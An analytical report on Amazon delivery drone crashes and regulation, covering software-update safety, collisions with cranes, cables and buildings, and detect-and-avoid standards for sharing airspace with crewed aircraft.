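In June 2021, a motor failed on an MK27 at 160 feet. According to the FAA report quoted by DroneDJ, the drone tumbled "in uncontrolled free fall", its lithium battery burned fiercely and the fire spread to several acres of wheat stubble. The Independent's *Amazon delivery drone sparked fire when it crashed into Oregon field* reports that the "motors" failed, in the plural. A drone with six motors should survive losing one but may not survive losing several. The usual risk calculation also leaves out the danger of fire, because it counts only people the drone hits.

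In November 2023, an MK27-2 lost all power because staff had fitted a battery without enough charge, according to the NTSB finding reproduced in Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 347993* (2023). Staff made the mistake while preparing the flight, but a regulator should also ask why the drone was able to take off. Checking the battery before launch would protect against the same mistake at every base.

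Two MK30s collided in September 2024 while Amazon was testing how the drone flies after a deliberate propeller failure. According to NBC Connecticut's summary of the federal crash report, the pilot caused the collision by mistake. The collision provides little evidence about how well an MK30 flies on five propellers, and more about how Amazon kept its test aircraft apart.

The crash on 21 February 2025 happened during the pause, 19 days before the FAA's approval. Amazon was testing the MK30's safe contingent landing. Staff had put a cart in the delivery area, and while the MK30 hovered there, an employee flew another drone above it. The MK30 detected the other drone and descended to avoid it, but hit the cart and came to rest on the ground beside the cart. The MK30 then made an unplanned vertical climb, began to oscillate and crashed.

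The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to keep clear of an obstacle, which led to a loss of control. It did not explain in its report why the drone took off again after coming to rest. The software may not have registered the landing, which would be the reverse of the December fault. The collision may also have damaged something, although Amazon reported no mechanical failure before the accident. The NTSB also listed the pilot's control of the aircraft as a factor, which is odd because it described the drone as making the manoeuvre automatically.

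That climb would be especially dangerous in a garden. According to Bloomberg, the MK30 has more exposed propellers than the MK27, and a resident might well walk up to a drone that seemed to have stopped. It is unclear whether the aircraft had the altitude update installed. An FAA representative took part in the investigation, so the agency probably knew about the climb before 12 March, but the NTSB did not publish its report until 9 May.

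| Date | Aircraft | What testers did deliberately | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | MK27 | No deliberate failure reported | Motor failure, fall and field fire |
| November 2023 | MK27-2 | No deliberate failure reported | Undercharged battery, loss of all power |
| September 2024 | Two MK30s | Simulated a failed propeller | Pilot error, mid-air collision |
| December 2024 | Two MK30s | Flew new software | False altitude, motors off in the air |
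| February 2025 | MK30 | Placed a cart below and flew a drone above | Hit the cart, then climbed after landing |

This list is incomplete. For example, Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 277409* records an MK27 mishap at Pendleton in February 2022 but lists the extent of the damage as unknown.

### Are test crashes to be expected?

Amazon says most of these crashes are part of testing. Stephenson said the company pushes its aircraft "past their limits" at a closed site and that "it would be irresponsible not to do that". This is partly right. If a test programme never produced a failure, its tests would probably be too easy, and a company that feared bad publicity from every broken drone might stop trying difficult things. If the December software had not yet reached customers, testing at the range also served its purpose by exposing the fault where nobody lived.

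The two December crashes were useful to Amazon, but it had not set out to cause them, and there is no sign that it was pushing the drones past any limit. They were flying a simulated delivery and returning to base, which is routine for a delivery drone. Any rain was light, and Amazon built the MK30 to fly in light rain.

When testers stop a motor to see whether the drone can get home, they are checking a danger they have already identified. A crash in that test shows the design's limits, and the regulator can ask for a stronger design or tighter operating rules. When a drone falls during a routine flight, the engineers have missed something and may have missed other things. The regulator should then ask them to review their whole list of dangers, starting with everything else that uses the faulty reading.

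Amazon's engineers list the dangers and create a test for each one, so a danger that nobody lists gets no test. Combinations of dangers are also easy to miss. In February, the drone had to avoid the aircraft above and the obstacle below at the same moment, although each task was familiar on its own.

The company can separate the two kinds of crash in a practical way by writing down before each test what it expects to happen. If the engineers predicted that the drone might crash, the crash is evidence about a known limit. If nobody predicted it, the crash should count against the design until the company finds the cause, even if the test was demanding. The written prediction would also prevent the company from deciding afterwards that it had expected the crash.

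The total number of crashes is much less informative. *Amazon drone deliveries nearly ready for prime time with Oregon crashes* (OPB, 2022) reports that Darryl Abling, the manager of the Pendleton range, called crashes "a drop in the ocean" and put them well below a tenth of a percent of flights. He expected all the companies using the range to make 15,000 to 17,000 flights in total that year, so a tenth of a percent would be about 16 crashes. We can learn little from this about any one company's drones. One crash per 1,000 flights would also be a terrible rate for a delivery service. At Amazon's volume in November 2026, it would mean about six crashes a day.

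### A procedure for judging an update

The FAA should not demand a ten-week pause for every update. A change to how a drone reports its battery level to the base needs much less scrutiny than one that affects when the motors stop. The following steps are for updates that could affect whether the drone stays in the air. The FAA's certification criteria for the MK27-2 support several of these steps, although those criteria do not formally apply to the MK30.

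1. Find out which functions the update changes, including those that only use its results. The MK27-2 criteria require Amazon to track every software change. Linking each requirement to its code and tests, as the DO-178C software standard requires, makes it easier to see what a change affects. For the December update, the list should have included every function that uses the altitude reading: holding height, releasing a package, landing in an emergency and shutting down the motors.

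2. Decide which of the old evidence still applies. If the update changes how the drone measures its height, the count of successful landings should go back to zero, even though the hours on the motors still count. ASTM's flight-test programme follows the same principle by requiring the same software throughout. Amazon would need 30,000 landings to show that false shutdowns happen in fewer than one in 10,000, and at the 48 flights a day that the FAA assessed for Pendleton, this would take nearly two and a half years. Test flights alone are therefore not a realistic way to check each update.

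3. Replay recorded sensor data through the new software. Amazon could run the logs of its 5,000 earlier test flights through an update on a computer and look for any moment when it would have registered a landing in the air. This costs almost nothing compared with flying. It works only if the logs contain the lidar's raw reflections, since an update that changes how the sensor processes them would have produced different height readings. Old logs also contain only the weather that the drones have already met. A replay could be part of the software tests that the MK27-2 criteria require, since the criteria leave the method open.

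4. Test the update in bad weather, and in more than one kind. The MK27-2 criteria and the UK's risk assessment both ask for evidence on bad weather. Engineers can start with the sensor on a bench, using sprayed water and blown dust. They can then fly the whole drone with the new landing detector recording its decisions but unable to turn off the motors. A false landing would appear in the log without costing an aircraft.

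5. Require an independent check before the motors stop. Amazon itself says that it borrows from airliner standards to remove single points of failure, and a lidar reading that can turn off six motors is exactly that. The second source should fail for different reasons. A contact switch would do, and so might a barometer, since the air pressure at 217 feet is about 0.8% lower than on the ground and the drone knows the height of its own launch pad. If the sources disagree, the motors should keep running, because a few extra seconds of power on a closed pad is much less dangerous than a fall from 200 feet. After an emergency landing in a garden, the drone also needs a reliable way to stay down, as the February crash showed.

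6. Release the update to a few drones first. The FAA was similarly gradual in letting Amazon fly without observers. The first drones with new software should fly at the range one at a time, with no second launch until the first has landed and staff have checked its log. This rule would probably have saved one of the two aircraft in December. The update could then go to a single base with few people under its routes, while the other bases keep the old version, so that one shared fault cannot bring down the whole fleet. Staff would have to manage two versions for a while, which is inconvenient but worth it for software that controls the motors.

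7. Agree in advance what will stop the release. A motor shutdown in the air should stop it immediately, and so should an unexplained disagreement between height sensors, even if the drone lands safely. The FAA reserved a similar power in Amazon's early exemption, No. 11290. But a ban on new launches does not protect the drones already in the air, which still have to land using the suspect software. The company therefore needs a tested way to bring them down without relying on the function in doubt, for example by having a pilot confirm each landing on camera before the motors stop.

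## Keeping clear of cranes, wires and buildings

A drone with working motors and a correct height reading can still fly into something. Between October 2025 and November 2026, Amazon's MK30s hit a crane, two overhead cables and an apartment building, and no public information links any of these collisions to a software update. An operator can find obstacles before a flight and route around them, or rely on the drone to detect them in flight. Amazon does both, but neither worked in Tolleson, Arizona, on 1 October 2025.

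### Two drones and one crane

Amazon's ground crews normally scanned the area around the Tolleson base from a rooftop each morning and again around midday. On 1 October they scanned at about 6:58 a.m. and saw nothing in the way. Workers then put up a mobile crane between 7:30 and 8:00, about 1.25 miles north-east of the base. The crane reached about 197 feet, and Amazon's planned route passed at about 200 feet, according to the NTSB's account on NTSB Reports, an independent site that republishes the agency's records.

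The first MK30 left at 9:47, flew north and turned east. It held that heading for 55 seconds, until its data stopped at 9:49:03, about 150 feet short of the crane. An MK30 at cruising speed covers that distance in a second and a half. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and was still assessing the strike at 9:58, when another MK30 hit the crane. Both drones' batteries came out and caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

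The crane went up at least half an hour after the morning scan, and the next scan was about four hours away. The crew might still have been warned, because the crane had arrived at the site at 5:30, almost 90 minutes before the morning scan. A folded crane among commercial buildings is hard to see from a roof more than a mile away, but a call to the building sites under the route could have revealed it. Scans show only obstacles that are already there, so the planner also needs to know what will go up before the next scan.

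Rooftop scans also get worse with distance. At the edge of the 7.5-mile service radius, a crane boom 5 feet wide looks about half as wide as the finest detail normal eyesight can make out. Crews with binoculars would do better if nothing blocked their view.

The weather was clear and calm, with ten miles of visibility, so an observer near the site could easily have seen the crane. The first drone's recorded track shows no attempt to avoid it. The second drone dropped from about 200 feet to 60 feet in four seconds, and its data stopped about 160 feet beyond the crane. It descended several times faster than normal, so it had probably already hit the boom and was falling, though it may instead have made a late attempt to dive under the boom.

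The crane operator estimated that the drones hit the crane at 150 to 165 feet, well below the 200 feet in the flight data. People easily misjudge heights from the ground, but if the estimate was right for the first drone, its altitude reading may have been wrong. Investigators could narrow down the height by measuring where on the boom the drones left paint.

### Why the second drone took off

The second MK30 did its hover checks at 9:41 but did not leave the base until 9:56:25, according to NTSB Reports. The first one's data had stopped more than seven minutes before that departure, so Amazon had time to keep the second drone on the ground.

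The NTSB's account gives no reason why Amazon didn't stop the next drone. Perhaps nobody noticed the loss of the first, although a remote pilot was supposed to be overseeing the flight. Staff may have noticed but taken it for a communications fault or an ordinary emergency landing, or they may have begun looking for the drone without any rule requiring them to stop the next one. Any of these would be a failure in how Amazon ran the service, regardless of what the drone's cameras could see.

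A sensible rule would be to stop launches on a route as soon as a drone on it loses contact, until someone knows why. There would be false alarms. If drones harmlessly lost contact once in 1,000 flights, an average Amazon base in November 2026 would have to close a route about once every three days. That is a small disruption compared with sending a second aircraft into the same obstacle, and the company can send drones by another route in the meantime.

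### How many flights pass an unrecorded obstacle

If an obstacle is equally likely to go up at any time between two scans, it goes unrecorded for half the interval on average. This gives a simple estimate of the exposure:

> average flights past a new obstacle before the next scan = flights per hour on the route × hours between scans ÷ 2

| Hours between scans | 1 flight per hour | 6 flights per hour | 20 flights per hour |
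|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 | 15 | 50 |
| 2 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 2.5 |

Tolleson's scans were about five hours apart, and two departures nine minutes apart is a rate of six or seven flights an hour. The last column is roughly the total traffic at an average base now. Amazon has 18 sites, according to Freedom Bunker's *Sorry, But You Can’t Park There* (2026). Nearly 6,000 flights a day, spread across those sites and a 16.5-hour day, comes to 20 an hour per site.

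A company that doubles its flights must halve the interval between scans to keep its exposure the same. Their timing also matters, because building crews tend to put up cranes early in the working day. The Tolleson crane would have stood unrecorded for about four hours, compared with an average of two and a half. Moving the morning scan to 8:30 would have caught it without any extra work.

Not every drone that flies past the obstacle will hit it. The crane had been up for about two hours before the first collision, so at six flights an hour, roughly a dozen drones should already have passed it. Either traffic on the route was lighter earlier that morning, or the boom was lower or pointing elsewhere.

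The two collisions also suggest that Amazon's drones share routes. If an average base sent its drones in straight lines to addresses spread evenly across its service area, an obstacle 200 feet wide at the crane's distance would be in the path of only about one outbound flight every ten or eleven hours. Shared routes make a single crane much more dangerous, but they also make the survey much easier. A corridor 200 feet wide and 7.5 miles long covers less than a third of a square mile, while the service area covers about 175. Amazon could inspect a few corridors every hour or watch them with fixed cameras, but it could not do either for the whole area.

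### Were the drones at fault?

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on 2 October and resumed them the next day, after finishing an internal review. The company was "confident that there wasn't an issue with the drones" or their supporting technology, spokesperson Terrence Clark said in Fox Business' *Amazon delivery drones crash into crane, prompting NTSB, FAA investigation*. It still added "enhanced visual landscape inspections" to look for cranes and other moving obstructions.

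The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association disagreed. In comments to the FAA on 3 October, AOPA (2025) declined to speculate about the cause but argued that two drones hitting the same obstacle within minutes "would seem to indicate that a systemic problem exists". AOPA had a motive to argue this, since it was campaigning against parts of the FAA's proposed drone rule, and it had little evidence, since the NTSB had not yet published any findings. Its inference is still reasonable, because the crane was missing from the plan for both flights and neither drone avoided it. The collisions were a common-cause failure, like the crashes of December 2024, but the shared fault may have been in the survey and the launch procedure rather than the software.

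Amazon's statement is defensible only if the MK30 was never meant to avoid a crane by itself while cruising. That is hard to reconcile with Amazon's advertising, which, as AOPA pointed out in an article on the collisions, promises a "best-in-class perception system to detect and avoid obstacles". Amazon's staff had also put a crane in the drone's path during testing. Either the drones were supposed to detect the crane and the technology failed twice in good weather, or Amazon was relying on checks made from a roof twice a day. The FAA should require Amazon to specify which kinds of obstacle the drone is meant to detect by itself at each stage of the flight.

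Unmanned Airspace's *NTSB releases preliminary findings into Amazon drone collision with crane* reports that the NTSB opened a Class 3 investigation, a category meant to identify underlying safety issues. In late August 2026, almost 11 months after the collisions, the records for both drones were still factual reports with no probable cause, and the agency does not appear to have given one since.

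### Three collisions near the ground

In Waco, Texas, on 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 drone had dropped its package and was climbing away when a propeller hit an overhead internet cable. The drone cut the cable and came down with damage to one propeller, and Amazon paid for the repair. According to Fox Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*, Amazon itself reported the event and had heard nothing further from regulators. The FAA was investigating, but the NTSB was not.

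The next collision was on 4 February 2026 in Richardson, near Dallas, where an MK30 hit the side of an apartment building. Amazon told FLYING that the drone was in vertical flight but didn't mention a safe contingent landing, so it is unclear whether the drone was delivering, leaving or looking for somewhere to land. A resident's video shows it moving slowly towards the wall before pieces fall. It dropped to a walkway and began to smoke with its propellers still turning, according to FLYING's *Amazon Drone Suffers Another Crash in Texas* (2026). Firefighters found no fire, and the building had minimal damage.

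The cause is not public. *Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone Strikes Richardson Texas Apartment Building* (Ishara, 2026) reports that Amazon began an investigation and that federal investigators were also examining the wreckage on 6 February. A large wall should be far easier to detect than a cable, so better wire detection might not have prevented this crash. The drone may have misjudged its position or been unable to hold it. A separate concern is that something kept the propellers turning after the drone hit the ground, where people could walk up to it, whereas in December 2024 the software stopped the motors too early.

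The most serious of the delivery cases happened in Huntington Woods, a suburb of Detroit, on 20 November 2026. An MK30 left a bottle of shampoo in Jim Brennan's back garden, then climbed into a fibre-optic cable, which knocked off a propeller. The drone wobbled out of control and landed on a neighbour's garage, pinned between the roof and an electrical cable. In WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage*, Brennan recalled thinking beforehand, "It's going to come up under that wire."

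Amazon's recovery team arrived within ten minutes but took about three hours to retrieve the drone, and the utility company had to cut power to a service line, according to Infobae's *Un dron de Amazon chocó contra un garaje durante una entrega* (2026). The collision damaged some roof shingles and temporarily cut off nearby residents' internet. The FAA opened an investigation. Michigan Public's *After drone crash-lands on Metro Detroit rooftop, federal regulators are gathering information* reported that the NTSB had not decided whether to open one, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* says both agencies are investigating.

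### "This was not a crash"

Amazon said of the Waco collision, "This was not a crash", according to The Independent's *Amazon under federal investigation after delivery drone cuts internet cable*. The company said the drone clipped a thin cable and then made a safe contingent landing, as designed.

This has some merit, because the drone came down largely intact and nobody was hurt, which is much better than a fall onto a garage. But it is hard to tell from the video how much control the drone had. CNBC, quoted on Slashdot, said that the motor appeared to shut off and the propellers were "windmilling slightly on the way down", meaning that the passing air was turning them. If all six motors had stopped, a 78-pound drone in vertical flight would have dropped quickly, yet Fox Business describes a slow descent. Some motors may still have been running, or the cable may have held the drone back.

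In a safe contingent landing, the drone is also supposed to search for a clear place to land. Amazon could support its claim by publishing the motor commands and showing that the drone selected its landing spot.

A drone that lands safely after a collision has still hit something it should have avoided, and the FAA's flight-hour test counts any collision as a failure. The drones in Waco and Huntington Woods failed in much the same way, and the outcome depended partly on which part of the drone touched the cable and how hard. A regulator that counted only crashes would have ignored the Waco collision, which happened a year before a similar one put a drone on a roof.

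Such warnings could also go unreported because of the legal reporting threshold. According to WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods neighborhood after hitting fiber-optic cable*, the FAA said operators must report serious injuries and damage of more than $500 to property other than the drone. A broken internet cable may well cost less than that to fix. The FAA should ask delivery companies to report every contact with an obstacle, whatever the damage costs.

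### Why thin wires are hard to detect

Wires are hard for cameras to detect mainly because they are narrow. Suppose a camera has 2,000 pixels across a 90-degree view. At a distance of 10 metres, a cable 1 centimetre thick is about one pixel wide. At 30 metres it fills a third of a pixel and blends into a background such as branches or a grey sky. A cruising MK30 covers 10 metres in a third of a second, so it would have almost no time to react.

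Judging the distance to a wire is even harder. A pair of cameras measures distance by finding the same point in both pictures, but one stretch of cable looks like the next. If the cable runs parallel to the line between the two cameras, the software can't identify which points match.

A scanning lidar has gaps between its pulses. If the pulses are 0.2 degrees apart, the gap at 10 metres is about 3.5 centimetres, wide enough for the cable to fit through. A pulse that does hit the cable may return only a faint reflection, because most of the light passes on either side. Engineers often discard faint, isolated reflections because they usually come from rain or dust. A filter that prevents false height readings could therefore hide wires if the company also applied it to obstacle detection.

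None of this fully excuses the two cable strikes. If a cable hangs at 20 feet and the drone hovers at 13 feet to release its package, the cable is about 7 feet away and five pixels wide in the camera image. The MK30 climbs at about 6 feet per second, so it would hit the cable in little more than a second. It needs to check for obstacles above before it starts to climb, but Amazon's public descriptions focus on what is below it.

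Both drones had also just come down safely. A drone that climbs through exactly the same column of air it came down through should meet few new obstacles. Brennan's account suggests that the Huntington Woods drone didn't do this, since he described it "coming down and back" into the garden. Amazon's logs would show how far apart its descent and climb were. Using the same path for both wouldn't help if the wind pushed the drone sideways or a cable swayed, but it requires no new sensor.

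### Sensors, maps, screening and height

Michael Healander, head of the drone traffic company Airspace Link, recommended "more detection on the aircraft itself" after the Huntington Woods collision. The Chinese drone maker DJI already sells an inspection drone that detects power lines with lidar and radar. Inspection is easier in one respect, because the operator knows there are lines nearby and usually flies beside or above them, while a delivery drone may have to detect an unexpected cable from below.

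Of these remedies, only good onboard sensing can deal with an obstacle that appeared five minutes ago. To check it, a regulator could ask for test approaches to wires of different thicknesses, from different directions, in low sun and against trees. By the same statistics as for flight hours, 300 independent approaches without a missed wire would show with 95% confidence that the drone misses fewer than 1 in 100 in those conditions. The company should also report false alarms, because engineers will be tempted to make a drone less sensitive if it abandons one delivery in ten because of harmless branches.

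Obstacle maps work well for large, fixed objects but are less reliable for cranes and for the cables that run from poles to individual houses. Healander acknowledged that some low-altitude locations "aren't mapped well enough". Outside the areas around airports, US rules generally require builders to notify the FAA only about structures and cranes taller than 200 feet. The Tolleson crane reached 197 feet, so a drone cruising at 200 feet could meet it even if everyone had followed those rules.

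A regulator should therefore check the map against what is on the ground. Inspectors could visit 300 addresses chosen at random and look for cables missing from the map. Finding none would suggest that the map is missing cables at fewer than 1% of addresses, but with nearly 6,000 deliveries a day, 1% would still be about 60 deliveries a day. For cranes, it would be useful to measure how long the operator takes to close a route after a crane goes up.

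Screening each delivery point is probably the fastest improvement Amazon could make. Amazon asks customers for about 10 feet of clear space, according to HNGN's *Amazon Delivery Drone Activates Safety Feature After Hitting Overhead Cable* (2025), but an empty patch of lawn can have a cable above it. The Brennans had expected a truck and learned that a drone was coming only seven minutes beforehand, too late to rely on the customer. Brennan's home is now on a no-drones list. Amazon could instead ask for a photograph of the sky above the delivery point before the first flight, or send someone to look. It could repeat the check from time to time because cable companies add new lines.

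The FAA could ask Amazon for its written clearance rule, the number of addresses the rule has excluded, and the results of surprise checks. If Amazon rejects almost no addresses in old suburbs full of overhead cables, the screening isn't working. Strict screening would make the service unavailable to some customers, but it would protect their neighbours.

Delivering packages from higher up would keep the drone out of the garden, but the MK30 would need a winch because dropped packages would hit the ground too hard. Ignoring air resistance, a package dropped from 13 feet lands at about 20 mph, and one dropped from 50 feet would land at nearly 40 mph with almost four times the energy. Customers have already complained about items damaged by drops from about 10 feet, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why did an Amazon drone crash in Huntington Woods, Michigan?* (2026). A winch would avoid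 the drop, but it adds weight and can jam.

Wing and Zipline both use a line, but only Zipline's drones hover well above the wires, at 300 feet. The droid and its tether still have to pass between the wires. A regulator should ask Zipline to snag the tether on a cable deliberately and show whether the drone can free itself, whether it can release the line if not, and where the droid would fall. It should also test what happens when a drone loses power at that height. A drone falling from 300 feet hits the ground much harder than one from 13 feet, but a parachute has time to open.

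## Keeping clear of crewed aircraft

Unlike cranes and cables, a helicopter can arrive over a drone's route a minute or two after coming into view, and a collision could kill the people on board. *Transforming Aviation* (2026), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reports that the NTSB had carried out 37 US drone investigations since 2006 and attributed five of them to a mid-air collision with a crewed aircraft. That is few, but for most of those years nearly all drones flew within their pilots' sight, so the count is a poor guide to the collision risk when thousands of drone flights a day are out of sight.

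### Five steps, and the time they take

Avoiding another aircraft takes five steps:

1. Detection: a sensor picks up the aircraft.
2. Tracking: software joins several detections into a path, which gives the aircraft's speed and direction.
3. Decision: the software or a remote pilot predicts whether the two paths will come too close.
4. Manoeuvre: the drone turns, climbs, descends or lands.
5. Confirmation: the system keeps tracking until the aircraft has passed, because its pilot may turn too.

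If a small aeroplane flying at 100 knots meets an MK30 cruising at 58 knots head-on, they approach each other at about 270 feet per second. If the drone takes five seconds to track the aeroplane and decide how to respond, and another ten to descend 100 feet, it must detect the aeroplane at least 4,000 feet away.

On a camera with 2,000 pixels across a 90-degree view, a fuselage 4 feet wide would fill a single pixel at 4,000 feet. The wings would span about nine pixels but be much less than one pixel thick. A camera that can find a fence while the drone hovers may therefore be useless for finding an aeroplane in time.

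### What each sensor can detect

A drone with an ADS-B receiver (ADS-B In) picks up the position, height and speed that other aircraft broadcast through ADS-B Out. One drone company told GAO that its drones detect these aircraft from a few miles away. In the example above, detection at three miles would give almost a minute's warning.

The other methods involve looking or listening for aircraft that aren't broadcasting, which the FAA calls "non-cooperative". Some of these aircraft, including many gliders and balloons, have no electrical system to power the broadcasting equipment. Crop dusters and some helicopters can legally fly without it if they stay low and away from busy airports, and the FAA lets some military and police flights switch it off. The table draws mostly on GAO's interviews with pilots' groups, drone companies and researchers.

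| Method | What it detects | What it misses or confuses |
|---|---|---|
| ADS-B In | Aircraft that broadcast, at long range | Aircraft that don't broadcast; aircraft behind hills; false or missing positions if someone jams or spoofs GPS |
| Cameras | Any aircraft in clear view, in all directions if there are enough cameras | Aircraft in cloud or darkness; birds that look like aircraft |
| Microphones | Engines and propellers, with a rough direction | Gliders and balloons; aircraft drowned out by wind or traffic |
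| Ground radar | Aircraft within range, by day or night | Aircraft beyond its short range; it is also hard to move |

Private pilots' groups want drones to combine ADS-B In with one of the other three methods. Their argument is sound because the methods fail for different reasons. A camera still works when GPS jamming disrupts ADS-B, for example, and ADS-B still works in the dark. One drone company objected that extra sensors make a drone heavier and therefore more dangerous in a collision. This concern is reasonable for a 14-pound Wing drone but much weaker for the 78-pound MK30, which already carries cameras, and it doesn't apply to radar on the ground.

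Pilots of crewed aircraft get little electronic help in detecting drones. The FAA generally bars drones from transmitting ADS-B because large numbers of them could saturate the frequency. The planned traffic management network is "strictly a drone-to-drone service", according to the Experimental Aircraft Association (EAA, 2025). Drones do broadcast an identification signal, called Remote ID, but GAO found that its range varies greatly between devices that meet the FAA's standard. The pilot of a small aeroplane therefore usually has to spot a drone by eye.

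### What the FAA has accepted

The three main delivery companies detect aircraft in different ways. Amazon relies heavily on onboard cameras, which the FAA accepted in place of human observers. Wing first uses the positions that aircraft broadcast.

GAO describes an unnamed company whose drones detect aircraft using microphones and ADS-B receivers, then avoid them automatically. The company may be Zipline, which GAO interviewed and which has developed a similar microphone system. Another company has FAA approval to combine ADS-B In with ground radar.

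By December 2025 the FAA had approved more than 1,000 waivers for flight beyond visual line of sight. Most rely on ADS-B In, which receives the positions that other aircraft broadcast. These waivers don't cover paid delivery, but they show what the agency has been willing to accept. That month, officials at the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, told GAO that ADS-B alone is not a reliable way for drones to avoid aircraft. A waiver may still be reasonable if its conditions keep the drone away from places where other aircraft fly without broadcasting.

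### The risk ratio

A list of sensors doesn't reveal how often a system prevents a collision. Engineers measure this with the risk ratio:

> risk ratio = probability of a near miss with the system ÷ probability of a near miss without it

They can also calculate it for collisions, but near misses are more common and so easier to count. A near miss usually means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A ratio of 0 means the system prevents every near miss, and a ratio of 1 means it makes no difference. A ratio above 1 means it causes more near misses than it prevents.

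Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 encounters with crewed aircraft would end in a near miss if the drone took no avoiding action, and that the drone detects the other aircraft in time in 90% of those 1,000. In 95% of those detections, it tracks the aircraft well enough to recognise the conflict, and 95% of the manoeuvres that follow keep the two apart until the aircraft has passed. The system then prevents 81.2% of the near misses (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.95), leaving 188.

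The drone can also cause a near miss by turning into the path of an aircraft that would have passed safely. If it does this 20 times in the other 9,000 encounters, the total is 208 near misses and the risk ratio is 0.21. Better manoeuvres would not help with the 100 aircraft that the drone fails to detect in time.

The ratio also depends on which other aircraft are flying. Suppose ADS-B In achieves a ratio of 0.05 for aircraft that broadcast but cannot detect the rest, for which cameras achieve 0.3.

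| Share of encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast | ADS-B In alone | ADS-B In and cameras |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.53 | 0.18 |

A perfect ADS-B receiver would lower the middle figure in the second column only from 0.24 to 0.20, while mediocre cameras lower it to 0.10. A regulator should therefore ask for separate ratios for aircraft that broadcast and aircraft that don't, and for a survey of how common each kind is at the site.

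A low ratio doesn't guarantee few collisions either, since the number of encounters matters just as much. If a drone without any system would have a near miss every 10,000 flight hours, a drone with a ratio of 0.2 would have one every 50,000. A fleet the size of Amazon's, flying 1,500 hours a day, would then have a near miss about every 33 days.

Very few of these near misses would be collisions. The near-miss zone is 1,000 feet wide and 200 feet tall, while the combined cross-section of a small aeroplane and a drone is about 42 feet by 12. If aircraft are equally likely to cross any part of the zone, about 1 near miss in 400 would be a collision, or one every 36 years for this fleet. At the 500 million deliveries a year that Amazon wants by 2030, there would be about six collisions a year under the same assumptions. The real encounter rate could be far lower or higher, so the FAA needs to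 measure it before fleets grow that large.

### Simulated encounters and test flights

Flying thousands of near misses would be unsafe, so engineers simulate them. They generate pairs of flight paths based on how aircraft fly, and run each pair twice, once with the drone's detect-and-avoid system on and once with it off. The risk ratio is the number of near misses with the system on divided by the number with it off.

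The simulation requires data on how well the sensors work, which has to come from test flights. A crewed aircraft flies towards the drone, with a safe height difference between them, while engineers record when the system first detects the aircraft, how accurate the track is and how the drone responds. The engineers can then simulate the same flights and check that the results match those recorded.

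Nine test flights without a late detection would show with 95% confidence that the drone detects an approaching aircraft too late less than 30% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 flights. These figures apply only to one set of conditions. A camera may do well against a white aeroplane in a blue sky but badly against a yellow crop duster flying below the drone over a field. Testing four kinds of aircraft from four directions in three kinds of light would take 432 flights, with nine for each of the 48 combinations.

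The 2020 edition of F3442, the standards body ASTM's specification for detect-and-avoid performance, also limits the near-miss ratio, to 0.18 for aircraft that broadcast and 0.30 for those that don't. The drone in the worked example, with a ratio of 0.21, would pass against aircraft that don't broadcast but fail against those that do. For less serious cases, in which the drone and an aircraft come within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of each other, the limits are 0.40 and 0.50 respectively. Europe's SORA method instead sets the limit by how likely the drone is to meet an aircraft, at 0.66 for air risk "b", 0.33 for "c" and 0.1 for "d".

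A company could still meet these limits by testing against an unrealistic set of encounters. If every simulated aeroplane flies straight and level in clear view, the ratio will be lower than it would be in a place where crop dusters climb suddenly from behind trees. The encounters should be based on local traffic, and somebody other than the company should choose them.

FAA officials told GAO that they have to assess each application individually because no standards currently exist for how operators test these systems or how well the systems perform. That suggests the agency was not treating ASTM's limits as a settled threshold for approval. If the FAA published the ratio it requires, even a provisional one, applicants would have less work and approvals would be easier to compare.

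### Who would have to give way

Under Part 107, a drone must give way to every other aircraft. Part 108, the FAA's proposed rule for routine flight beyond visual line of sight, would instead give drones "presumptive right-of-way" over crewed aircraft (FAA, *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations*, 2026). Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that the final version was still under White House review on 3 December 2026, so these terms may change.

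Under the proposal's four exceptions, a drone would give way to a crewed aircraft that is broadcasting its position, taking off from or landing at an airport or heliport, flying in Class B or C airspace, or flying over a Category 5 area. Class B and C airspace surrounds the busier airports. Category 5, the densest of five population categories, mainly covers big-city centres, so most suburban deliveries would fall outside it.

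The National Agricultural Aviation Association (NAAA) represents crop-dusting businesses and pilots. Its *FAA Proposes UAS Flight Restriction Areas Over Critical Infrastructure* describes an exception for drones, which would not have to give way to any aircraft in "shielded areas" within 50 feet of power lines, substations, railway tracks, bridges and pipelines.

| Where the aircraft meet | Crewed aircraft broadcasts | Crewed aircraft doesn't broadcast |
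|---|---|---|
| Most low airspace | Drone gives way | Crewed aircraft gives way |
| Take-off or landing at an airport or heliport | Drone gives way | Drone gives way |
| Class B or C airspace, or a Category 5 area | Drone gives way | Drone gives way and must be able to detect the aircraft |
| Shielded area | Drone need not give way | Drone need not give way |

CSIS explains that the FAA would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting their position, but only in Class B and C airspace and Category 5 areas. At a small rural airfield, a drone would have to give way to a landing aeroplane it might be unable to detect. The FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet* says drones would not be allowed to interfere with traffic at airports and heliports. Pilots there would rely on drones to stay away, which should work at a marked airfield but not when an air ambulance without a working transmitter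 lands on a road.

### The drone companies' case

Drone companies argue that a drone can give way only to an aircraft it can detect. In AVweb's *Part 108’s Implications for Drone and GA Safety*, a speaker named Ramsey, from a company that makes position beacons, says that range, weather and light limit radar and cameras. He has a commercial interest, but researchers told GAO much the same about these sensors. A drone can avoid a crewed aircraft from miles away if the aircraft broadcasts its position. The companies say that pilots of aircraft that don't broadcast should look out for drones.

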